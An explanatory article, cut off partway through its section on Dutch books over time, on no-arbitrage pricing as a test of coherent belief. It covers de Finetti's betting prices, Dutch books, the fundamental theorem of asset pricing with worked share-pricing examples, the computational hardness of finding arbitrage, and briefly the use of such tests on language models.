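# No-arbitrage pricing as a model of coherence in learning agents

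## Beliefs as prices, and what it means to be exploited

No-arbitrage pricing is a method in finance for determining which prices can coexist in a market. It assumes that no trader can find a set of trades that costs nothing, never loses money and sometimes makes money. Statisticians and philosophers use a similar assumption to study belief. They treat a person's confidence in an event as the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and they call her coherent if nobody can make a guaranteed profit by trading with her at her own prices. More recently, researchers have applied the same test to computer programs that learn, including language models.

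The betting argument is the older of the two. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti set it out around 1930, and finance theorists reached much the same mathematics in the 1970s, mostly without crediting him. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023) covers this history. People still disagree about how much the test shows. If bettors keep finding flaws in an agent's prices, and the agent keeps repairing them until nobody can exploit it, its prices will behave like probabilities. It is harder to say whether they are the agent's own probabilities or only a set of numbers that are consistent with each other.

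### States, claims and stakes

A state is one complete way things might turn out, described in as much detail as the bets require. *Making a Market* (2016), a blog post that explains the subject through a friend's poker night, uses four states, because the friend either wins or loses and the pot either reaches 100 dollars or falls short. Exactly one of the four will happen. An event is any collection of states, so "the friend wins" contains two of these states. A claim is a ticket that pays a stated amount, usually 1 dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise.

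A claim's stake, S, is the amount it pays if the event happens. At a price of p per dollar of stake, the buyer pays pS. She gains a net S(1 − p) if the event happens and loses pS if it does not. At a price of 0.6, a stake of 50 dollars costs 30, and the buyer ends up either 20 ahead or 30 behind. The seller's gains and losses are the same with the signs reversed, which is why a sale is often written as a purchase with a negative stake.

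A claim can also be conditional. A ticket on "the pot reaches 100 dollars, given that the friend wins" pays 1 dollar if both things happen and nothing if he wins a smaller pot. If he loses, the seller refunds the price of the ticket. De Finetti used such bets to define the probability of one event given another.

### De Finetti's proposal

In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a claim that pays 1 dollar if the event happens. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, restate this definition in English and add that, for de Finetti, probability had no meaning beyond it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had independently reached a similar view in 1926, but his paper came out only in 1931, after his death.

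The agent's willingness to take either side of a bet is the main reason its price reflects its real opinion. Gillies illustrates this in *The subjective theory* with a share dealer. If a client says he wants to sell, the dealer will quote a little less than he thinks the shares are worth, because he hopes to buy them cheaply, and if the client says he wants to buy, the dealer will quote a little more. If the client doesn't say which he wants, the dealer has no reason to adjust the price either way. So in de Finetti's scheme, the agent names the price before the bettor chooses the stake and the direction of the bet.

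The stakes also have to be small relative to what the agent owns. Someone with 500 pounds in savings would be foolish to bet all of it on tomorrow's weather at any price near her real opinion. Ramsey worried that bets can also be too small, since people cannot be bothered to think about trifles. Gillies answers that a sensible experimenter can usually find an amount in between.

Small stakes also serve a mathematical purpose, which is to justify combining bets. Nau and McCardle assume that an agent who will accept each of two bets separately will accept them together, because neither is large enough to change what the other is worth to her. Most Dutch books combine several bets and so need this assumption, but it can fail. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek imagines two bets whose prizes are each too small to cover a bus fare but together would cover it. A stranded traveller reasonably values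 the pair at more than the sum of the values she gives each bet alone. Requiring the bets to be small does not fully answer this example, because even a dollar matters to her when she needs it to complete the fare.

### Rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.6

An agent might price a claim that pays 1 dollar if it rains tomorrow at 0.60 dollars, and a claim that pays 1 dollar if it doesn't rain at 0.60 dollars too. Each price looks reasonable by itself. But a bettor can sell the agent one of each for a total of 1.20 dollars. Exactly one of the claims will pay, so the bettor hands back 1 dollar and the agent loses 0.20 dollars whether or not it rains.

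| What the agent holds | Net result if it rains | Net result if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim on rain, bought at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Claim on no rain, bought at 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Both claims | −0.20 | −0.20 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of trades at the agent's own stated prices that loses the agent money in every possible state. With a stake of 100 dollars on each claim, the agent loses 20 dollars. If the agent had priced both claims at 0.4, the bettor would have bought the pair for 0.80 and collected 1, again gaining 0.20.

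The bettor doesn't need a forecast. Hájek points out that he doesn't need to be clever or hostile either, because a well-meaning fool who stumbled on these two trades would make the same 20 cents. Knowing more about the weather doesn't create a Dutch book if the prices don't already allow one. *Making a Market* gives a contrasting example from poker, in which a market maker (someone who always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade) charges 0.50 for a claim on an outcome that is almost certain. Customers who buy 100 claims pay 50 dollars and will very probably collect 100. This mistake is expensive, but it isn't a Dutch book, because the market maker keeps the 50 dollars if the outcome doesn't occur.

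The 20-cent loss is sure only in the sense that it follows if the two sides place the bets and settle them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* observes, an agent can protect itself by refusing to bet, and a bettor who took the opposite side of both trades would give it a sure gain of the same size. An agent with incoherent prices may therefore never lose any money. Ramsey, and later the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, took the loss to be a vivid sign of a different fault. Holding both tickets is equivalent to holding a dollar, yet the agent values the tickets at 1.20 and the dollar at 1. That is wrong even if nobody ever bets against the agent. Hájek is not fully persuaded, since someone who rejects the assumption about combining bets will deny having valued any one thing twice. That denial looks strained in the rain example, where only a few cents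 are at stake. Some agents, however, cannot refuse to trade. A market maker quotes prices to all comers, so for it the loss should be read literally.

Real dealers protect themselves more simply, by quoting one price for buying and a higher one for selling. Nau and McCardle include this gap, the bid-ask spread, in their version of the theory. Suppose the agent will buy either weather claim at 0.45 and sell either at 0.60. A bettor who sells it both claims collects 0.90 and owes 1. A bettor who buys both pays 1.20 and collects 1. Both bettors lose money, and no other combination of these trades guarantees a profit. But the prices no longer determine a single probability of rain, since any value from 0.45 to 0.55 is consistent with all four quotes.

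### Arbitrage without a Dutch book

A Dutch book must take money from the agent in every state. Finance often uses a weaker condition. *Arbitrage*, a reference article on the history of the term, gives a strict definition, in which a trader invests nothing and makes a certain profit, and a looser one, in which she invests nothing, loses in no state and gains in at least one. "Arbitrage" here has the looser sense, so Dutch books are one kind of arbitrage.

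The difference shows up when an agent puts a price of zero on something that could happen. Suppose tomorrow will be exactly one of rainy, snowy or dry, and the agent prices the three claims at 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The prices add up to 1, as probabilities should, and no set of trades wins in every state. But a bettor can take the snow claim for free. If it snows, the agent owes her a dollar, and if it doesn't, no money changes hands. She has an arbitrage even though the agent is coherent in de Finetti's sense.

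Philosophers noticed this gap in the 1950s. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Abner Shimony's definition, under which betting rates are strictly incoherent if there is a series of bets on which the agent can never gain and would lose money in at least one eventuality. Hájek calls such a series a semi-Dutch book and doubts that it exposes the same fault as the rain example. An agent that is completely certain there will be no snow can admit that snow is logically possible and that it would lose a dollar if snow fell, and still consistently say that it isn't worried. The agent may be overconfident, but it has not assigned two values to the same thing.

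The stricter standard is also hard to reconcile with learning. An agent that sees rain and becomes certain of it will from then on price "it did not rain" at zero, even though a dry day was logically possible. Hájek reports that the philosopher of science John Earman considered this a serious problem for anyone who wants both the stricter standard and this kind of learning. The conflict goes away if the agent may remove a state from its list of possibilities once the evidence has ruled it out, but then someone has to decide when the evidence has done so.

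The definitions differ further when there are infinitely many states. Maggis considers a claim that always pays more than 0 and at most 1, and an agent that prices it at zero. The buyer gains in every state, but the gain can be arbitrarily close to zero. De Finetti's definition of a sure loss requires a fixed minimum loss, so the agent is still coherent by that definition. This can't happen with finitely many states, because the smallest gain is then a fixed minimum.

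### What counts as a learning agent

A learning agent here is anything that states prices that change with evidence, computation or training. It doesn't have to be a person or own any money. For example, a forecaster who raises the price of a bet on rain from 0.6 to 0.8 after looking at a radar map has learned from evidence.

Computation can move a price without any new information about the world. Someone who hasn't worked out whether a large number is prime may price the claim "this number is prime" at 0.5, then run a program and change the price to 0 or 1. This kind of learning is hard to fit into the definition of a Dutch book, because whether the number is prime is not a matter of chance, so an agent that offered to trade at 0.5 was exposed to a sure loss all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses similar cases and suggests that a middling price may still be reasonable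 for an agent that doesn't know the answer. A bettor who also doesn't know the answer can't tell which side of the trade to take.

Training changes an agent's prices by changing the agent. Engineers do this to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, by adjusting its internal numbers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, take the probabilities a model states for a set of events and treat them as prices at which an imaginary bettor can trade. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes Dutch books as a training objective for such models. In this setting, researchers can calculate the bettor's trades and the model's loss without anyone placing a real bet.

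### Three claims about an agent's prices

The claim that an agent's prices are its probabilities may mean only that the prices fit some probability distribution, which is a way of dividing a total of 1 among the states. Checking this takes a list of the states and some arithmetic. Prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain pass, as do 0.05 and 0.95, but 0.6 and 0.6 fail because they add up to 1.2. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing explains why this check is equivalent to looking for a Dutch book.

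The claim that the distribution is the agent's own belief is stronger. De Finetti makes it true by definition, because he defines your probability as the price at which you would trade either way. Most later writers think there is a belief behind the price and that the two can differ. In one of Hájek's examples, a person needs one more dollar to get home and will pay more for a bet than its expected winnings for a chance at that dollar. In another, a husband's wife hates his betting on politics, so placing the bet changes his confidence that she will be in a good mood. An agent's wealth and attitude to risk can make its prices differ from its beliefs more systematically. The agent may also have no opinion at all. A program that copies its weather quotes from a betting exchange is as coherent as the exchange, but its prices reflect other people's beliefs.

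Coherent prices need not be accurate. De Finetti used to have his students state betting prices on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. According to Gillies, the porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football. Coherence would not have closed that gap, since a student's prices can be coherent even if she knows nothing about the teams. An incoherent agent can even be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose it rains on 60 percent of days like tomorrow. An agent that prices both rain and no rain at 0.6 is exactly right about rain and off by 0.2 on no rain, while an agent that prices them at 0.05 and 0.95 is off by 0.55 on both. A bettor can take 20 cents from the incoherent agent whether or not it rains. She would make much more on average by buying rain from the coherent agent at 0.05, but she needs to know something about the weather, and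 she loses 5 cents if the day is dry.

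## A one-period market: the fundamental theorem of asset pricing

Prices for rain and no rain are easy to check, because they should add up to 1. An agent that prices dozens of overlapping claims is harder to check, because a bettor may need to combine many of them to find a Dutch book, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing replaces this search with a search for a probability distribution that fits all the prices. In a market with finitely many states, where everyone trades today and collects tomorrow, there is no Dutch book exactly when such a distribution exists. There is no arbitrage exactly when at least one such distribution gives every state a probability above zero.

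### When a distribution fits the prices

The states are numbered from 1 to m, and X(s) is what a claim pays in state s. A dollar lent today returns R dollars tomorrow for certain, so R is 1.08 when the interest rate is 8 percent. Someone who borrows P dollars to buy a claim owes PR dollars tomorrow, and her profit in state s is X(s) − PR. We assume for now that each claim has a single price at which anyone can buy or sell any amount.

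A distribution q, with probabilities q(1) to q(m), fits the prices if every claim satisfies

P = [q(1)X(1) + q(2)X(2) + … + q(m)X(m)] / R.

The price is then the expected payoff under q, discounted at the riskless rate. Equivalently, the expected net profit on every trade is zero under q. Finance writers call q a risk-neutral probability because a trader who believed q and cared only about her average profit would think every price fair.

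### The proof

A fitting distribution rules out a Dutch book. If each trade has zero expected profit under q, so does every combination of trades, because expectations add. A Dutch book makes a profit in every state, so its expected profit would have to be positive. An arbitrage may make a profit in only one state and break even in the others. Its expected profit is also positive if q gives that state a positive probability. If q gives the state zero probability, the arbitrage can exist, so ruling out arbitrage requires a q that gives every state a positive probability.

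The harder part is to derive q from the absence of arbitrage. We can represent each combination of trades as a point whose m coordinates are the bettor's net profits in the m states. With two states, this is a point on a sheet of paper.

1. Let L be the set of points the bettor can reach. She can enlarge any trade, reverse it or add it to another, so L is flat and passes through the origin. It may be a line, a plane or something similar in more dimensions.
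2. Let D be the set of points whose coordinates are all at least zero and add up to 1. With three states, D is a triangle. A bettor with an arbitrage could rescale it until its profits added up to 1, which would put it in D. If there is no arbitrage, L and D don't meet.
3. There is then a shortest straight line from L to D. Say it runs from a point l in L to a point d in D, and let v be the arrow d − l.
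4. The arrow v is at right angles to L, since otherwise moving l along L would shorten the line. In coordinates, v(1)x(1) + … + v(m)x(m) = 0 for every point x in L. Write this sum as v·x.
5. For any point e in D, v·e is at least v·d, since otherwise moving d a little towards e would shorten the line. And v·d equals v·(d − l), because v·l is zero. That is the squared length of v, which is positive. Now choose e to be the corner of D with a 1 in state s and zeros elsewhere. Then v·e is just v(s), so v(s) is positive, and this works for every state.
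6. Divide v by the sum of its coordinates. The result is a probability distribution that is positive in every state and under which every trade has an expected profit of zero.

Mathematicians call this a separating hyperplane argument, because a flat surface at right angles to v fits between L and D.

If the market has arbitrages but no Dutch book, L touches D without containing any point whose coordinates are all positive. A flat surface through the origin can still contain L and keep all those points on one side. The perpendicular arrow pointing to that side may have a zero coordinate, but it can't have a negative coordinate for any state, because a point with a large enough profit in that state would then be on the wrong side. In the earlier example with rain at 0.6, snow at 0 and a dry day at 0.4, the only distribution that fits gives snow a probability of zero.

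Finance theorists became interested in the theorem after Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published their work on option prices in 1973. According to the reference article *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Stephen Ross gave the first precise version, but his separation argument could not guarantee a probability above zero in every state. Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska added the missing argument for finitely many states. The logicians John Kemeny and Abner Shimony had already proved much the same result about bets.

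Nau and McCardle prove a version for agents who will make some trades in one direction only. They use a variant of Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, for any list of arrows and any target point, either some sum of the arrows, each stretched or shrunk but never reversed, reaches the target, or a flat surface through the origin separates the target from all of them. When the bettor can't reverse her trades, the points she can reach form a cone, and the fitting distribution gives her an expected profit of zero or less on each trade.

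### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti's result about betting prices is a special case. If we ignore interest, so that R is 1, and each claim pays 1 dollar if an event E happens, then the claim's expected payoff is q(E). The prices fit q exactly when the price of each claim is the probability of its event under q. Such prices follow the usual rules of probability: no price is negative, the prices of E and not-E add up to 1, and the price of "E or F" is the sum of the prices of E and F when they can't both happen.

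The multiplication rule for conditional bets takes one more step. Suppose a ticket on E given F costs c, which is refunded if F doesn't happen. The buyer's expected profit is q(E and F) − c·q(F), and setting this to zero gives q(E and F) = c·q(F).

An agent that breaks this rule loses money even if each of its prices looks sensible. In the poker example, it might price a ticket on "the friend wins" at 0.50, a ticket on "he wins and the pot reaches 100 dollars" at 0.30, and a conditional ticket on "the pot reaches 100 dollars, given that he wins" at 0.50 instead of 0.60. A bettor buys the conditional ticket, sells one ticket on him winning with a pot that reaches 100 dollars, and buys half a ticket on him winning. These trades bring her +0.50, −0.70 and +0.25 if he wins and the pot reaches 100 dollars; −0.50, +0.30 and +0.25 if he wins a smaller pot; and 0, +0.30 and −0.25 if he loses. She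 gains 5 cents in each case.

De Finetti proved each rule separately by solving a system of linear equations. Nau and McCardle explain that later writers realised all the rules follow from the duality theorem of linear programming, which pairs each problem about choosing quantities with another about choosing prices. Here the bettor chooses how much to trade, and the probabilities solve the paired problem.

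### A share that pays 36 or 12

Nau and McCardle work through a share that costs 20 dollars today and will be worth 36 in a good state or 12 in a bad one. Riskless loans return 1.08. If q is the probability of the good state, the price fits when

20 = [36q + 12(1 − q)] / 1.08.

Multiplying both sides by 1.08 gives 21.6 = 12 + 24q, so q = 0.4. The bad state gets 0.6.

These probabilities determine the price of every other claim on the two states. A ticket that pays 1 dollar in the good state should cost 0.4/1.08, or about 0.370 dollars. A trader can confirm this without probability by building the ticket herself from shares and a loan. If she buys *a* shares and will owe *b* dollars on the loan, she needs 36*a* − *b* = 1 in the good state and 12*a* − *b* = 0 in the bad state, so she buys 1/24 of a share and repays 50 cents.

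| | Today | Good state | Bad state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 1/24 of a share | −0.833 | +1.50 | +0.50 |
| Borrow 0.463 at 8 percent | +0.463 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | −0.370 | +1.00 | 0 |

If somebody offers to buy the ticket for 0.40, she can sell it to him, build a copy for 0.370 and keep 3 cents. If somebody offers to sell it for 0.35, she can buy it, make the opposite trades in the share and the loan, and keep 2 cents. She makes these profits whatever she thinks the chance of the good state is, so 0.4 need not be anyone's estimate of that chance.

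Chen and Kay (2026), in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, trace tickets of this kind to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Economists call the price of such a ticket a state price. The risk-neutral probability of a state is its state price multiplied by R, here 0.370 × 1.08 ≈ 0.4. Chen and Kay also give a shortcut for two states. If the share's value is multiplied by u in the good state and by d in the bad one, then q = (R − d)/(u − d). Here u is 1.8 and d is 0.6, so q = 0.48/1.2 = 0.4.

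The shortcut gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only if R lies strictly between d and u, which means a share price between 11.11 and 33.33. If the share cost 10, a trader could borrow 10 to buy it, then owe 10.80 and hold a share worth at least 12, which is a Dutch book against whoever sells at 10. If the share cost exactly 36/1.08, or about 33.33, she could sell a borrowed share and lend the money. She would then receive 36 and owe a share worth either 36 or 12. She would break even in the good state and gain 24 in the bad one, so she would have an arbitrage but no Dutch book. The only probabilities that fit this price are 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one.

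The same method can correct a business decision. In Nau and McCardle's example, a company can spend 104 dollars on a plant that will return 180 in the good state and 60 in the bad one. Five shares return the same amounts and cost 100, so building now is a poor deal. The company could instead buy a licence to wait a year and build only in the good state, when the plant would cost 112.32 and the company would gain 67.68. A manager who thinks the states are equally likely expects the share to return 20 percent. If she discounts the licence at that rate, she will value it at 28.20, which is too high because the licence is riskier than the share. She could get the same payoffs for 25.07 by buying 2.82 shares, partly paid for with a loan of 31.33.

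### When only one distribution fits

With two states, traders can build any pattern of payoffs from the share and the loan, so the market is complete. Only one probability distribution fits the prices, because the cost of building the ticket on each state determines the ticket's price and therefore the state's probability.

Suppose there is also a middling state in which the share is worth 24, and the share still costs 20. The probabilities a, b and c of the good, middling and bad states now have to satisfy 36a + 24b + 12c = 21.6 and a + b + c = 1. Any a from 0 to 0.4 works, with b = 0.8 − 2a and c = 0.2 + a. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 fit the price, and so do 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. No combination of the share and the loan pays 1 dollar in the good state and nothing in the other two.

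The same thing happens in any incomplete market that has no arbitrage. If traders can't build some payoff pattern, we can change the probabilities slightly, keeping them all positive, without changing the price of any traded claim. Opening a market in the missing claim fixes the probabilities. For example, if a ticket on the middling state traded at 0.185, b would have to be 0.2 and the other two probabilities 0.3 and 0.5.

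Until then, the existing prices only put limits on a new one. *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) derives these limits in general. A new claim must cost at least as much as any traded combination that never pays more, and at most as much as any that never pays less. For the ticket on the good state, the range runs from 0 to 0.370. Every price in this range is coherent, but the two endpoints allow arbitrage. At 0.370, a bettor can sell the ticket and buy 1/24 of a share with the same loan as before. She breaks even in the good and bad states and gains 50 cents in the middling one.

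If an agent prices only a few things, its prices may not determine a single probability for the rest, even if they are coherent. A complete set of prices does determine the probabilities, but they still depend on the currency. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, an agent pays a third of a dollar for a 1-dollar ticket on each of three states. A euro will be worth 1.10, 1.20 or 1.30 dollars, depending on the state. A ticket that pays 1 euro in the last state is therefore worth 1.30/3, or 0.433 dollars, today. A certain euro is worth 1.20 dollars today, so the ticket costs 0.361 euros. The three probabilities are 0.306, 0.333 and 0.361 in euros, but all a third in dollars. Both sets are coherent and describe the same willingness to trade, so if the agent has one belief about the three states, at least one of the sets does not represent it.

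### Separate buying and selling prices

When an agent buys at one price and sells at a higher one, a distribution fits if the discounted expected payoff lies between the two prices. If a dealer buys the share at 19 and sells it at 21, the probability of the good state in the two-state market can be anything from 0.355 to 0.445. If two distributions fit a set of quotes, every mixture of them fits too, so the fitting distributions form a convex set.

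Nau and McCardle picture this with three states, where every distribution is a point in a triangle. A buying and a selling price for the ticket on one state restrict the agent to a band across the triangle. Prices for a second state add another band crossing the first, and prices for bundles of tickets can rule out more points. The agent is coherent as long as some point remains, and it has a single probability distribution only if exactly one does.

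The same reasoning applies to a group of agents. Suppose Anna's quotes for rain fit any probability from 0.45 to 0.55, and Ben's fit any from 0.60 to 0.70. Both are coherent, but a bettor can buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains from Anna for 55 cents, sell it to Ben for 60 cents and keep the 5 cents. To rule this out, at least one probability distribution has to fit everyone's quotes. If Ben's range ran from 0.55 to 0.65, only 0.55 would fit both. The market would then have an exact probability of rain, although neither Anna nor Ben has one.

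### Can counting equations replace the proof?

The theorem also seems to fill a gap in the usual arguments for expected utility. Arguments against circular preferences support ranking outcomes that are certain. Dutch book arguments are often used to show that if an agent values a gamble by a weighted sum of its outcomes, the weights should be probabilities. These arguments don't explain why the agent should use a weighted sum. The theorem derives the weighted sum from assumptions about trades.

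A quick way to argue for this without geometry is to count unknowns and conditions. With N claims and M states, a bettor looking for an arbitrage chooses N quantities to meet M + 1 conditions, one for the payoff in each state and one for the cost today. Someone looking for weights chooses M numbers to match N prices. A system of equations usually has a solution when it has at least as many unknowns as equations. So if there are more claims than states, the bettor should find an arbitrage, and otherwise there should be weights that match the prices.

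This helps in remembering the theorem but doesn't prove it. A market can have more claims than states without allowing an arbitrage. Rain at 0.6, no rain at 0.4 and a certain dollar at 1 are three claims on two states, and their prices are consistent. The weights can also be negative. If the 36/12 share cost 10, the equations would give the good state a weight of −0.05 and the bad state 1.05. These weights match the prices of the share and the loan, even though those prices allow a Dutch book.

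In that case, a trader can exploit the negative weight by building the ticket on the good state. A weight of −0.05 means that somebody pays her to take a ticket that can never cost her anything. This argument works only if she can build the ticket. With the middling state added and the share at 20, the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7 match both prices, but no trader can build the ticket on the middling state from the share and the loan, so the negative weight gives her nothing to exploit. Positive weights, such as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, also match both prices. Counting equations doesn't show that positive weights must exist, but the separating hyperplane argument does.

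Even the full proof relies on the assumption about combining bets, which Hájek's stranded traveller doesn't satisfy. This assumption is close to a fact about how trading works in a large market, but for one agent's preferences it is nearly the same as assuming that the agent values a combination of gambles at the sum of their separate values, which the theorem was supposed to explain.

### Using the theorem to justify decisions

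*What were you thinking?* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) applies the theorem to people who make decisions on behalf of others. A fund manager states the guaranteed payoff she considers equal in value to each of her investments. The investments' payoffs in each state are known and measured in utility. Her valuations are justified if a single probability distribution makes every investment's expected payoff equal to the value she gave it.

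They describe the test as a debate. The manager wins if she can produce such a distribution. A skeptic wins if he can find a combination of the investments that pays less in every state than the same combination of her stated values. By the theorem, exactly one of them can win.

In the example, global warming has two possible long-run effects. One investment pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a safe one pays 0.4 in both. The manager picks the safe one, so she must value each of the others at 0.4 or less. The skeptic points out that a portfolio of half of each risky investment pays 0.5 in both states. Any single probability distribution would therefore value the portfolio at 0.5, but her valuations imply at most 0.4, so no such distribution can justify her choice.

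She can reply that she never had a single probability she trusted. Gilboa and Samuelson extend the test to a manager who has a set of distributions and values each investment at its lowest expected payoff across the set, a rule called maxmin expected utility. If her set contains every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for the first state, each risky investment is worth 0.4 to her. The skeptic may now treat only one investment as undervalued. For any one investment, some distribution in the set gives an expected payoff equal to her valuation, and under that distribution the expected payoff of every other investment is at least her valuation of it. The skeptic can't use his original combination because it needed both risky investments to be undervalued.

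This defence works only for the prices at which she buys. If she also sold both risky investments at 0.4, the skeptic could buy the pair for a sure profit, like the bettor who bought both weather claims at 0.4. To be safe, she would have to charge 0.6 for each, the highest expected payoff in her set. So a set of probabilities again results in a bid-ask spread, with a bid of 0.4 and an ask of 0.6.

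Passing the test doesn't show that the manager had these probabilities in mind. Gilboa and Samuelson imagine a venture capitalist who decides by intuition, advice and guesswork, and only afterwards looks for beliefs that would support the decision. The test by itself also doesn't exclude unreasonable beliefs, such as probabilities that would justify a preemptive strike on Mars. Excluding them requires adding valuations that the manager must accept.

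### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, coherent prices can fail to add up. Suppose someone will draw a positive whole number, and an agent charges nothing for a ticket on each number but 1 dollar for a ticket that pays whatever the number is. No finite set of the free tickets covers every number, so nobody can construct a Dutch book. The prices obey the addition rule for any finite number of events but not for infinitely many, because infinitely many zeros don't add up to 1. Mathematicians call such a probability finitely additive but not countably additive.

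De Finetti accepted prices like these, but finance theorists usually want to exclude them. A ban on arbitrage doesn't always do so, because whether the prices allow arbitrage depends on whether drawing one particular number counts as possible for practical purposes. David Kreps proposed a stricter condition, called "no free lunch", which also excludes profits that a bettor can only approach. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, a bettor pays 1/k for a claim on the number drawn, n. The claim pays 1/n if n is at most k, and 1/k otherwise, so it always pays at least 1/n. The price approaches zero as k grows, so in the limit she gets a positive payoff for nothing. Schervish and colleagues show that every set of prices that is only finitely additive allows a free lunch like this.

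Payoffs without an upper limit cause a different problem. Suppose a claim pays n dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. The chance of this is 1/2 for n = 1, 1/4 for n = 2, and so on, so the expected payoff is 2 dollars. An agent that prices the ticket on each n correctly can still price the claim at 4 dollars, or 400, and be coherent. A bettor who sells it to the agent for 4 dollars will probably profit, but no finite set of tickets protects her against a very long run of tails. A price below 2 dollars would be incoherent, because versions of this claim with a capped payoff have prices as close to 2 dollars as one likes. The agent could even set different prices for two such claims on identical coins.

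Changing the currency makes the fault visible in the agent's probabilities. Schervish and colleagues let a euro be worth n dollars if the first head comes on toss n, and let the agent price a euro at 4 dollars. Measured in euros, the probability of that outcome is n/2^(n+2). Over all n, these probabilities add up to only one half.

### How hard it is to find a Dutch book

An agent that prices a finite list of yes-or-no propositions avoids these problems, but the number of states can be enormous. Thirty independent propositions have more than a billion combinations of true and false. Logical connections between propositions rule out some combinations, but they also make it harder to tell whether the prices are consistent with each other.

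Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, use an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. If A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, then "if A then B" can't have probability 0.6. The statement is true only when A is false or B is true, and those have probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, so its probability is at most 0.5. If an agent trades bets that pay $1 at these probabilities, a bettor can sell it the conditional statement for 60 cents, buy B for 30 cents and buy "not A" for 20 cents. She keeps 10 cents, and the bets she bought always pay at least as much as she owes.

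In general, the problem is to decide whether any distribution fits the stated probabilities of a list of propositions. If any distribution fits m stated probabilities, there is one that gives a positive probability to at most m + 1 states. A coherent agent can therefore always give a fairly short demonstration of its coherence by presenting that distribution, which anyone can check directly. Finding the distribution is harder. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

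This remains true even when each proposition mentions at most two basic facts, although it is then easy to check whether the propositions can all be true together. The proof turns a map-colouring puzzle into a set of prices. Each region has three tickets, one for each colour, priced at 1/3 of a dollar each. Further tickets cost 1 dollar each and pay unless a region has two colours or two neighbouring regions share one. These prices are coherent exactly when three colours are enough for the map. If they are, swapping the colours around in a valid colouring produces three valid colourings, and giving each a probability of 1/3 yields the ticket prices. A bettor who could always tell whether such prices allow a Dutch book could therefore solve every puzzle of this type.

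Checking whether a given set of trades is safe is also hard for the bettor. Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, gives computer-checked proofs that this is equivalent to maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), the problem of finding how many propositions on a list can be true at once. In his example, A means that the Nasdaq index rises 1 percent by Friday, and B means that the S&P 500 does. One person is selling A at 0.40 and B at 0.50, and another will pay 0.30 for "A and B" and 0.70 for "A or B".

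The bettor takes all four offers. Buying A at 0.40 has the same result as selling "not A" at 0.60, and buying B at 0.50 has the same result as selling "not B" at 0.50. So she has in effect sold four tickets for a total of 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.70 = 2.10 dollars. Exactly two of them pay in every case. If both indexes rise, "A and B" and "A or B" pay. If only one rises, "A or B" and the "not" ticket on the other index pay. If neither rises, "not A" and "not B" pay. She therefore always pays out 2 dollars and keeps 10 cents.

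Doty also proves that trades guarantee a profit exactly when a matching inequality holds for every probability distribution. It would be impossible to check every distribution individually, but the companion entry *A Sound and Complete Calculus for Probability Inequalities* proves that it is enough to check those that make each proposition certainly true or certainly false. This is because every other distribution is an average of these, at least when there are finitely many states.

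Doty calls the connection between his results and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing "purely superficial", because his markets have individual orders at fixed odds and he doesn't construct a pricing distribution. That seems too strong for a one-period market. His bettor can make 10 cents because no distribution fits the four quotes, as the theorem predicts.

The computational difficulty also protects agents with incoherent prices, because a bettor can't make trades that she can't find. But the difficulty depends on how the propositions are connected. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast method for propositions that each mention at most two basic facts, as long as the links between the facts never form a loop. If an agent's incoherent prices are all on such propositions, it can't expect the same protection.

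## A market open on two dates: what no-arbitrage asks of learning

In a one-period market, the agent states its prices once and the bettor makes all her trades at those prices. But a learning agent changes its prices, so a bettor can trade with it, wait until it has learned something, and trade again. An agent can be coherent in both the morning and the evening and still lose money to someone who trades with it at both times. To prevent this, it has to set its evening prices by Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for learning from evidence.

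### The price of a called-off bet

Let E be the event that it rains tomorrow and F the event that the barometer falls this evening. A called-off bet on E given F is the same as the conditional ticket in the poker example, so the seller refunds the price if the barometer doesn't fall.

The multiplication rule already fixes the price of this bet, and a trader can reach the same answer by building the bet from ordinary tickets. If it costs c, then one ticket on "E and F" together with c tickets on "not F" has the same payoffs, so the two should cost the same. With P standing for the agent's prices, this means

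c = P(E and F) + c[1 − P(F)], and therefore c = P(E and F) / P(F).

This works as long as P(F) isn't zero. If the agent prices F at 0.5 and "E and F" at 0.3, then c is 0.6. This number c is the conditional probability of E given F. An agent conditions on F when it learns F and makes c its new price for E.

Nothing so far obliges the agent to do this, because the 0.6 it quotes this morning is the price of a conditional bet, which is separate from the price it will quote for rain this evening.

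### A Dutch book over time

The philosopher David Lewis found a way to exploit an agent that plans to do anything else, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. Suppose the agent has the prices above but plans to price rain at 0.5 if the barometer falls. A bettor who knows the plan makes three trades.

1. This morning, she sells the agent the called-off bet on rain for 60 cents.
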